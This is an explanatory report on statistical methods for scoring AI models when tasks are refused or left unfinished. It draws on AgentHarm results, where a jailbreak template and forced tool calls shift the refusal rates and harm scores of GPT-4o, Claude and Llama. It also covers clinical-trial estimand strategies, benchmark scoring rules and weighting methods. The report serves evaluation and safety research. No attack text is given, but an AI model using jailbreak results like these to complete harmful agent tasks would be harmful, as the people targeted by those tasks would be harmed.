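### Did the attack only reduce refusals?

All these ranges assume that the attack never made an agent refuse a task it would otherwise have attempted. Lee calls this assumption, known as monotonicity, "fundamentally untestable" when researchers see only who received the treatment, who has an outcome and what that outcome was. Imai points out that they can check one implication, that the attack must not lower the overall completion rate.

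Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate on the public set rose from 83.7% to 90.5% under the template attack, so the model attempted about 25 tasks instead of 43. At least 18 tasks must have gone from attempted to refused. Its refusal rate on the private set rose from 72.0% to 75.8%, and Llama-3.1 405B's rate on the public set rose slightly, from 91.2% to 92.0%.

The direction can also change with the kind of task. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried the template on a smaller set of similar requests that needed only a written answer, and it cut Haiku's refusals from 88.6% to 72.7% but raised Claude 3 Opus's from 93.2% to 100%. On matching agent tasks, it raised Haiku's refusals and cut Opus's. Forced tool calls don't always shift refusals in the same direction either, since they raised Opus's refusals on the private agent tasks from 66.7% to 77.3%.

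None of this proves that the template made GPT-4o refuse anything new. GPT-4o attempted 93 more public tasks with the attack than without it, which could mean that it added 93 tasks and stopped attempting none, or added 103 and stopped attempting ten. But a template that provokes refusals in some models may well provoke a few in others, perhaps because its odd wording is a warning sign.

Chance can also switch a task from attempted to refused. *RAW* (2026), a method for studying how people react to refusals, uses this variation by comparing prompts that a model happened to refuse with near-identical ones that it answered. Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced this randomness in their main tests by using a temperature of 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next token each time.

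### Bounds without monotonicity

Without the assumption, the always-attempted share is also uncertain. Lundberg and Cho bound it using the two completion rates. It is at most the smaller rate and at least the sum of the two rates minus 1. For example, if 80% of items are complete under one condition and 70% under the other, between 50% and 70% are complete under both.

For GPT-4o the smallest possible share is 0.511 + 0.864 − 1 = 0.375 of all tasks. That is 73.4% of the tasks it attempted without the attack and 43.4% of those it attempted with it. Both averages now need trimming:

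lowest average with the attack: (0.842 − 0.566) / 0.434 = 0.636

lowest average without the attack: (0.901 − 0.266) / 0.734 = 0.865

The highest average is 1 in both cases. The effect therefore lies between 0.636 − 1 and 1 − 0.865, or between −36.4 and +13.5 points. The range is nearly twice as wide as before, though it still rules out a total loss of skill.

For Claude, the range on the private set becomes −87 to +100 points, so the evidence of an improvement disappears. On the public set, its two completion rates add up to 98.1%, and Lee notes that the bounds are uninformative when the rates sum to 100% or less, because the two conditions might have no completed items in common.

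### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

A *sensitivity analysis* covers the cases between assuming monotonicity holds exactly and not assuming it at all. The researcher varies the size of the violation and recalculates the result. For GPT-4o, that size is the number of tasks it attempted without the attack but refused with it. That number can't exceed 36, the total it refused under the attack.

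| Tasks that went from attempted to refused | Always-attempted tasks | Effect of the attack, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (monotonicity) | 135 | −16.8 to +9.9 |
| 5 | 130 | −21.3 to +10.3 |
| 10 | 125 | −26.1 to +10.7 |
| 18 | 117 | −30.8 to +11.4 |
| 36 (the most possible) | 99 | −36.4 to +13.5 |

The fourth row shows roughly what would happen if refusals with the attack were unrelated to refusals without it. The true number is probably lower, since a task alarming enough to be refused under a jailbreak is likely to be refused without one too. *Beyond principal ignorability* (2026) uses a similar scale in a general method. One of its parameters describes how closely completion under one condition is related to completion under the other, and a value of 1 means they are unrelated among items with the same recorded features.

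Another sensitivity analysis keeps monotonicity and varies the gap between the two groups of tasks. Lundberg and Cho give a formula for the bias of a simple comparison, which for an attack that only adds attempts becomes

true effect = observed difference + (1 − *q*) × (*A* − *B*)

GPT-4o's observed difference is 84.2 − 90.1 = −5.9 points, and 1 − *q* is 0.41. The true effect is −5.9 points if the attacked agent did equally well on old and newly attempted tasks, and zero if it did about 14 points better on the old ones. A gap of that size is plausible because GPT-4o had been trained to avoid the newly attempted tasks, and that training may still lower its performance even when it doesn't refuse outright.

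A researcher who is confident that the always-completed items score at least as well on average as the others can tighten the bounds without guessing the size of the gap. This assumption is called *mean dominance*. For GPT-4o, it raises the lower bound to the observed difference, giving a range of −5.9 to +9.9 points. It is harder to defend for Claude on the private set. Claude averaged only 37.4% on the tasks it attempted without the attack, so those tasks may have been unusually difficult for it.

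Lundberg and Cho show how much each assumption narrows the bounds, using data on motherhood and hourly pay. After adjusting for recorded differences between women, they bounded the effect on log pay between −0.61 and +0.60 for mothers who would work with or without a child. Assuming monotonicity narrowed the range to −0.15 to +0.14, and adding mean dominance gave −0.16 to +0.02. An extra assumption shouldn't lower the bottom of the range, so that small drop is presumably simulation noise. The usual regression on employed women gave −0.01, with a confidence interval of −0.03 to +0.02. This estimate looks far more precise only because it leaves out the uncertainty about who would have kept working.

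### Using what is known about the items

Recorded features can narrow the bounds with less need for justification. Suppose the analyst in the 100-item example learns which requests were hard. Both models complete all the easy items, so there is nothing to trim there. The new model completes only one in five hard items, but the old model scores 0.5 on every hard item, so trimming either end leaves the old model's average at 0.5. The old model's average on the always-completed items is therefore 0.833, and the range of −0.10 to +0.167 shrinks to the single value −0.10.

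Real features never predict scores this well. They narrow the bounds to the extent that they predict scores or completion, and Lee proves that using them can't make the bounds wider.

Dividing items into groups by hand becomes impractical when there are many features, because most groups end up nearly empty. Samii, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests*, instead use random forests, which combine many decision trees. For each item, the method uses items with similar features to estimate what share of the larger completed group is always-completed and where to trim the scores. It then averages the resulting bounds over all items. To avoid overfitting, it fits the estimates on one part of the data and calculates the bounds on another.

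They also relax monotonicity by letting its direction depend on the features. Their main example is an experiment that invited 986 Americans to a video chat with a supporter of the other party. The researchers told only some participants about their partner's politics. Of those told, 45.2% completed the chat and the follow-up survey, compared with 39.5% of the rest. The information may have attracted people who would have found chatting with a random stranger dull, while putting off people who dislike the other party. A test suggested that monotonicity was false for the sample as a whole. Samii and colleagues allowed for both directions, used features such as age, education and earlier attitudes, and estimated that the information raised warmth towards the other party's voters by between 0.272 and 0.355 on a rescaled measure.

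An AI evaluator could use a request's topic, length and language in the same way. The method could handle a jailbreak that leads to fewer refusals for requests about fraud but more for requests about violence. It fails if, among requests with the same features, the jailbreak turns some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals. It also needs a fair amount of data. Samii and colleagues tested it on simulated samples of 400 to 2,000, whereas AgentHarm's public set has 264 tasks.

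### What the AgentHarm ranges leave out

Given the assumptions, the ranges describe the runs that took place. They aren't confidence intervals, and a different set of tasks would have produced different ranges. The lower bound of +0.8 for Claude on the private set is especially fragile. If a single attacked run had scored 0.3 lower on its 0-to-1 scale, the bound would have dropped to about zero.

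Lee gives a formula for the uncertainty in each bound, which accounts for the amount to trim being an estimate. In the Job Corps data, estimating that amount was the largest source of error in the upper bound. But the formula treats every observation as independent, and AgentHarm has four versions of each base task, so its 132 private tasks come from only 33 base tasks. An analyst could repeatedly draw base tasks at random, keep all four versions together and recalculate the bounds each time, but this requires the individual results, not just the published averages.

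The ranges also leave out any harm in runs that the judge labelled as refusals. This matters little for GPT-4o, whose refused runs contributed about 2.4 of its 48.4 points of harm without the attack and essentially nothing with it. Refused runs contributed a larger share for Claude on the private set without the attack, about 2 of 12 points.

### What results for each task would add

Most of this uncertainty exists because the published results don't include each task's refusal label and harm score under both conditions. With that data, anyone could compare GPT-4o's scores on the shared tasks directly and count the tasks that went from attempted to refused. That count would replace the table of guesses above with one known row.

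A benchmark's developers can do this without revealing any harmful prompts, including those in the private set. For each model and attack, they need to publish only the number of tasks of each of the four types and the two average scores on the tasks attempted both times. Finding out how often a task changes type by chance would still require repeated runs.

Records for each item can't supply results for runs that never happened. *Evaluating Budgeted Context Projection with Unexecuted Companion Runs* (Zhang, 2026) examines a test of whether an agent still answers questions about software correctly when excerpts replace long tool outputs in its context. The test software ran the full-context and shortened-context versions one after the other, and skipped the second if the first used up its 12 requests without answering. In the 15 pairs where both versions answered, each was right 12 times,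 so they appear tied.

There were 27 pairs in all, however. The full version had 14 successes and seven runs that never took place, so it could have had 14 to 21 successes. The shortened version had 12 successes and three missing runs, so it could have had 12 to 15. Shortening the context would therefore have changed the number of successes by between 12 − 21 = −9 and 15 − 14 = +1. These bounds cover every pair and don't assume monotonicity, because each missing run would have either succeeded or failed. The evaluator could have found the exact difference by completing the ten missing runs.

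## Scoring every item, forcing completion and weighting

The AgentHarm bounds are wide because they rely on so few assumptions about the missing results. An evaluator who wants a single number can give each unfinished item a fixed value, make the model finish it, or use similar completed items to represent it. These methods measure different things, so the evaluator first has to decide what to measure.

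Drug regulators expect the same choice from anyone who runs a clinical trial. The European and US guidance on estimands shares one text, ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), or E9(R1) for short. (ICH is an international council that harmonises the technical requirements for medicines.)

### Five ways to handle an interruption

An *intercurrent event* is something that happens after treatment starts and either changes what a measurement means or makes it impossible. For example, a patient might switch to another drug or die. The natural counterparts in an AI evaluation are refusals, abstentions and abandoned runs. ICH describes five strategies for handling intercurrent events, and one trial can use different strategies for different events.

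| Strategy | What the trial does | Counterpart in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Uses the patient's measurement whether or not the event happens | Grade whatever the user receives, even if a fallback model wrote it |
| Composite | Counts the event as part of the outcome, for example as a failure | Give each unfinished item a stated value and average over all items |
| Hypothetical | Asks what the outcome would have been without the event | Make the model guess, or run a version that doesn't refuse |
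| While on treatment | Uses measurements up to the event | Add up an agent's harm or cost until it stops |
| Principal stratum | Studies patients who would (or would not) have the event | Compare two models on the items both would complete |

Comparing completed-only scores isn't on the list, and ICH warns against the same kind of comparison between groups of patients.

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) applies E9(R1) to AI agents and cites an example of this from Cho and Park, who studied agents with a library of reusable instructions called skills. The agents did better on tasks where they looked up a skill than on tasks where they didn't, but the two groups of tasks differed substantially in difficulty. On the tasks where they looked one up, the agents did worse than they did on the same tasks with the library switched off.

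Some matches in the table are loose. The treatment policy strategy needs an outcome that can be measured after the event, so ICH rules it out for outcomes that don't exist after death. It works for an AI system with a fallback model, but a refusal with no fallback answer can't be graded for accuracy. One solution is to choose an outcome that exists whether the system answers or refuses. *RAW*, for example, measures whether the user continues the conversation.

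The while-on-treatment strategy can make an agent look safe just because it stops early. ICH advises researchers who use this strategy to report how long patients went before the event, and an evaluator can similarly report how many steps the agent took before it stopped. The comparison with clinical trials is also imperfect because an agent's harm may continue after it stops, for example if it has left a faulty program running.

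The match is closest for the principal stratum, which evaluators can often observe directly. ICH advises reporting the proportion of patients in the stratum, if known.

ICH distinguishes missing data from intercurrent events. If a patient stops taking the drug, that is an intercurrent event. If the clinic loses touch with the patient, the measurement is missing, as *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) also explains. In an AI evaluation, a lost log file is likewise missing data. Server crashes are harder to classify. Zhang lists infrastructure failures among an agent's intercurrent events, which seems right if users would experience the same crashes. A crash on the evaluator's own computers is missing data.

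The reason each result is missing therefore matters. ICH notes that "loss to follow-up" may mean the patient quit because the drug wasn't working. Similarly, an "error" in an evaluation log may be a refusal.

### What a failure is worth

Whole-sample scores use the composite strategy, and the value they give to a failure is a judgement about costs. Robot navigation has a well-known example. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended *success weighted by path length*, or SPL:

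SPL = (1/N) × Σ *S* × *ℓ* / max(*p*, *ℓ*)

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *S* is 1 if the agent reaches its goal and 0 if not, *ℓ* is the length of the shortest route and *p* is the length of the route the agent took. A failed attempt adds zero but still counts in *N*, so an agent can't raise its score by giving up on the long routes.

An agent that always reaches the goal but takes a route twice as long as the shortest one scores 0.5, the same as an agent that takes the shortest route half the time and fails the other half. A hospital that uses robots to deliver medicine would presumably much prefer the first agent.

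SPL also requires the agent to signal that it is done. An agent that stops beside the goal without signalling gets zero, because Anderson and colleagues didn't want to reward agents for reaching the goal by accident. *Teledrive* (2024), which describes a robot for remote visits, criticises SPL for treating all failures equally and adds a variant called SoftSPL that takes account of how far from the goal the agent ended up. SoftSPL suits a search where getting close is useful, but not a delivery. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) still uses the original measure for 180 tasks in the game Minecraft, with zero for every failure.

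Other benchmarks ask models to write fast programs. A wrong program has a running time, but nobody cares how quickly it produces the wrong result. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, test models on *kernels*, which are small programs that do the heavy calculation on a graphics chip. Their measure avoids giving a wrong kernel any speed at all:

fast_p = tasks with a correct kernel more than *p* times as fast as the reference / all tasks

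A wrong kernel simply fails the test. With *p* = 0, the measure is the share of correct kernels, whatever their speed.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted to compare models that write a few very fast kernels with models that write many slow ones. Which model scores higher on fast_*p* can depend on the choice of *p*. Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 kernels right, 20 of them faster than the reference, while model B gets 30 right, 25 of them faster. A wins on fast_0 by 90% to 30%, but B wins on fast_1 by 25% to 20%. If the user already has a working kernel and only wants a faster one, fast_1 is the relevant score.

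But fast_1 gives a kernel that is 1% faster the same credit as one that is ten times faster. Benchmarks that average the speed-ups keep that information, but they need a value for failures. *HPC-Bench* (2026) gives an incorrect program a speed-up of 0, while *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives it 0.5. *AscendGYM* (2026) gives a task a speed-up of 1 if the model finds no improvement, because the reference program stays in place.

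The results in *D2K-Bench* show how much this choice matters. Li and colleagues take the geometric mean over 26 tasks, so a failure at 0.5 exactly cancels a success at twice the baseline speed. (A value of 0 wouldn't work here, because a single failure would make the whole score zero.) Changing the value of a failure from 0.5 to 1 multiplies a model's score by 2 to the power of (failures/26). For GLM-5.3, which failed five tasks, that gives 1.18 × 2^(5/26) = 1.35. These are the results for models working without expert guidance, with the last two columns worked out from the published scores:

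| Model | Tasks correct | Failures count as 0.5 | Failures count as 1 | Failures dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 1.18 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| Kimi-K3 | 22 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.35 |

GPT-5.6 Sol beats GLM-5.3 if a failure counts as 0.5, loses to it if a failure counts as 1, and would tie with it if a failure counted as about 0.86. If the benchmark dropped failures, GLM-5.3 would also overtake Claude Opus 4.8, which got every task right.

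The best value for a failed task depends on what the user would run instead. *D2K-Bench* measures speed relative to the first correct kernel that Fable 5 wrote for each task, so a value of 1 suits a user who already has that kernel. A user with only the ordinary PyTorch version would fall back to a speed of 0.056, and counting each of GLM-5.3's five failures at that value would give it a score of about 0.77. The benchmark also fails kernels that give the right numbers but break its rules on how they must be written, and some users might be happy with such a kernel.

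### Making the model answer

In the earlier quiz example, a model answered 80 of 100 questions and got 60 right. If the evaluator then tells it to guess the other 20 and it gets 6 right, its accuracy over the whole quiz is 66%, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide how to score blanks. The I-CALM experiments used this kind of second round. Anthropic's helpful-only models similarly provide answers to questions that other models would refuse.

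Forced completion is a hypothetical strategy, and it rests on an assumption: forcing changes whether the model answers but not how good its answer is. For the 80 questions that the model answers anyway, this means that

quality when forced = quality when free to decline

The other 20 have no unforced answer to compare, so the evaluator has to assume that the forced answer is as good as the one the model would have given if nothing had kept it from answering.

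This can fail because guesses may depend on the wording of the prompt, a helpful-only model may still hold back, and removing a model's refusal training may change its other skills.

Evaluators can check part of the assumption by using the forcing prompt on the questions that the model already answered. If the model still gets about 60 of the 80 right, the prompt probably does little damage. If it gets 52, the prompt has lowered accuracy on those questions by ten points, and the 66% is suspect. Even a good result doesn't show that the prompt is harmless on the other 20, because the model had already behaved differently on those by not answering them.

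ICH is wary of hypothetical strategies, partly because the hypothetical is often vague. The phrase "if the patient does not take additional medication" could describe a patient who can't get the medication or one who doesn't need it. "If the model does not refuse" is just as ambiguous. The developer might have removed the refusal training, or the user might have reworded the request to sound innocent, and the answers could differ between the two cases.

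According to ICH, a drug's effect if every patient had been able to continue taking it isn't well defined until someone explains how they would have continued. ICH adds that a patient's inability to tolerate a treatment may be evidence that it won't work for them. If an agent hits its step limit, the evaluator can test how it would do with 200 more steps. But it isn't clear what "if it hadn't got stuck" would mean, and getting stuck is good evidence that the agent can't do the task.

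A forced score also predicts users' experience poorly. ICH says that preventing events that would normally happen in practice makes a trial less representative, and a customer who gets a refusal can't switch to a helpful-only version of the model.

### Weighting by the chance of completion

Sometimes the evaluator has only a log of past requests and can't run the model again. *Inverse probability weighting* lets the completed items represent the ones that are missing:

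estimated average = (1/N) × Σ *C* × *Y* / π(*X*)

*C* is 1 for a completed item and 0 for an unfinished one, *Y* is the item's quality, *X* stands for its recorded features, and π(*X*) is the probability that the model completes an item with those features. A completed item that had a one-in-three chance of completion counts three times, once for itself and twice for similar unfinished items.

Here are four requests, two easy and two hard. The model always answers easy requests and answers half of the hard ones.

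| Request | Completed | Quality | Chance of completion | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | yes | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Easy 2 | yes | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard 1 | yes | 0.5 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Hard 2 | no | unknown | 1/2 | none |

completed-only score: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.767

weighted estimate: (0.9 + 0.9 + 2 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.70

The weighted estimate is right if the model would also have scored 0.5 on the second hard request. In general, weighting requires that completion be unrelated to quality among items with the same recorded features. If the model declined the second request because it was much harder than the first, and would have scored only 0.1 on it, the true average is 0.60, and the evaluator could not detect the error from the table.

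The method also needs every item to have some chance of completion. If a filter blocks every biology question, there are no biology answers to give extra weight. Very small chances are also a problem, because an item with a 2% chance of completion gets a weight of 50 if it is completed, so one lucky answer could change the whole result. *RAW* keeps its estimated chances between 0.02 and 0.98, so no weight exceeds 50. This makes the estimate less noisy but may bias it slightly, since some conversations get less weight than they should.

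Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found that weighting can fail even when the weights look sound. They used one model's logged replies to evaluate other models, giving more weight to replies that the model being evaluated would have been likely to write. On 4,961 chatbot prompts, this method ranked pairs of models correctly 47% of the time with the best-stabilised weights, about the same as chance. Generating fresh replies and scoring them with a calibrated AI judge ranked pairs correctly about 94% of the time.

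The weights had passed a standard check, the effective sample size, which is (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*². For the four requests above it is 4²/6, or about 2.7, so the three weighted answers are worth about 2.7 equally weighted ones. But the check uses only the cases in the data, and the logged replies rarely included the kind that the other models would typically write, so there was little to weight. This failure should be less common with completion, which is simpler than the wording of a whole reply, but it can still happen. If there were a fifth request that the model never answers, the effective sample size would still be about 2.7.

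### Adding a prediction of quality

*Doubly robust estimation* combines the weights with a prediction of how good each answer would be. If *m*(*X*) is the predicted quality of an item with features *X*, then

estimated average = (1/N) × Σ [*m*(*X*) + *C* × (*Y* − *m*(*X*)) / π(*X*)]

The first term fills in a prediction for every item. The second corrects the predictions using their errors on completed items, with more weight on items the model seldom completes.

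Suppose an analyst correctly predicts 0.9 for easy requests but predicts 0.6 for hard ones, which is too high. The predictions for the four requests average 0.75. The prediction for the first hard request is 0.1 too high, and that error counts twice, so the correction is −0.2/4 = −0.05 and the estimate is again 0.70. The next table also shows what happens if the analyst wrongly thinks the model always answers hard requests.

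| Predicted quality of hard requests | Assumed chance of completing them | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (wrong) | 1/2 (right) | 0.70 |
| 0.5 (right) | 1 (wrong) | 0.70 |
| 0.6 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) | 0.725 |

The analyst gets the right answer if either the predictions or the chances are right, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply doubly robust estimation to missing human ratings. People who rate chatbot replies may skip the most disturbing ones, which would make the chatbot look safer than it is. The researchers ask an AI model to rate each reply as someone with the rater's age, background and other characteristics would, then use those ratings to help predict the missing ones. In their simulations, the method gave less biased estimates than two leading methods that ignore how the ratings went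 missing.

A partly weighted method doesn't always beat a simpler one. Landesberg and Narayan expected it to win in their comparison, but it ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly, against 94.4% for judging fresh replies directly, because the weighted part had mostly added noise.

Double robustness also does not correct for bias from features that nobody recorded. If the second hard request would have scored 0.1, the estimate is still 0.70, compared with a true value of 0.60.

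### Assumptions that the data can't test

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) warn in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that an analyst can't validate a model of the selection process from the labelled data alone. The model relies on an assumption about the ungraded items, and the labels only show how good the graded ones are.

User ratings make the problem easy to see. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations and gets 30 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Both of these explanations fit perfectly:

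| | Satisfied users | Share who rate | Dissatisfied users | Share who rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 500 | 6% | 500 | 6% |
| Explanation 2 | 900 | 3.3% | 100 | 30% |

The chatbot satisfies half of its users under one explanation and nine in ten under the other. More conversations of the same kind wouldn't show which is right, because both explanations predict the same number of each rating.

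*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested corrections for selection bias on a dataset whose true quality was known, using simulated feedback in which unhappy users were more likely to respond. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical corrections without outside information were still off by 22 to 33 points. Adding rough figures for how often each kind of user responds reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

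They say that operators can get such figures from any feedback channel, but the counts alone aren't enough, because they are 30 and 30 under both explanations above. An operator would need another source, such as a survey that asks a random group of users whether they were satisfied.

Kawano and colleagues recommend random selection for evaluation in general. If the evaluator chooses which items to grade at random, each item's chance of selection is known and doesn't have to be estimated. To show the alternative, they used conversations that users had already rated, and sampled rejected replies about twice as often as other replies. When they ignored this imbalance, the bias persisted however many replies they added, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

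An evaluator can estimate the quality of the answers a model refused to give by following up a random sample of its refusals. Suppose a model answers 8,000 of 10,000 requests with an average quality of 0.8. The evaluator draws 100 of the 2,000 refused requests at random and runs them on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, whose answers have an average quality of 0.5. The estimate for all requests is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. This takes 100 extra runs instead of 2,000. The estimate assumes that forcing the model to answer doesn't change the quality of its answers, but it doesn't assume that the refused requests resemble the answered ones.

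### Choosing a number to report

ICH asks researchers to decide on the question before they design the trial, and not to base it on the available data. The same order makes sense for an AI evaluation.

| Question | Estimand | What to do with unfinished items |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm will the deployed system do? | Average harm over all requests, with the usual safeguards on | Count any harm done before the model stopped, and enter zero only after checking |
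| How well does the system serve its users? | Average value to the user over all requests, or an outcome that exists for everyone, such as whether they come back | Give a value that reflects what a blank costs the user |
| What can the underlying model do? | Average quality if the model attempted every item | Force an answer or use a version that doesn't refuse, with weighting as a fallback |
| Did training change the quality of the answers? | The SACE, alongside the change in completion rate | Leave out items that only one version completes, and say how many there are |

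Reporting more than one of these numbers takes little extra work. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of how fast AI-written software repairs run, compares four models on the cases each one solved, on the cases all four solved, and in pairs. Readers can then see whether a model's lead depends on which cases it solved.

For a comparison of two models on the same items, a minimum report would contain:

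1. the number of items, how many each model completed, and why it didn't complete the rest;
2. each model's completed-only score;
3. each model's whole-sample score, with the value given to each kind of unfinished item;
4. the number of items that both models completed, that only one completed and that neither did, with both models' averages on the shared items;
5. any harm or cost recorded in unfinished runs.

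For the earlier 100-item example, in which the new model gives worse answers and declines 40 hard items, most of this fits in a small table:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Items completed | 100 | 60 (40 declined) |
| Completed-only score | 0.70 | 0.733 |
| Whole-sample score, blanks as zero | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Items completed by this model only | 40 | 0 |
| Score on the 60 shared items | 0.833 | 0.733 |

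A reader who disagrees with scoring a blank as zero can use another value. If a blank is worth *v*, the new model's whole-sample score is 0.44 + 0.4*v*, which equals the old model's 0.70 only if *v* is 0.65. The old model averaged 0.5 on the 40 items the new model left blank, so for the two models to tie, a customer would have to prefer no answer to the old model's answers.
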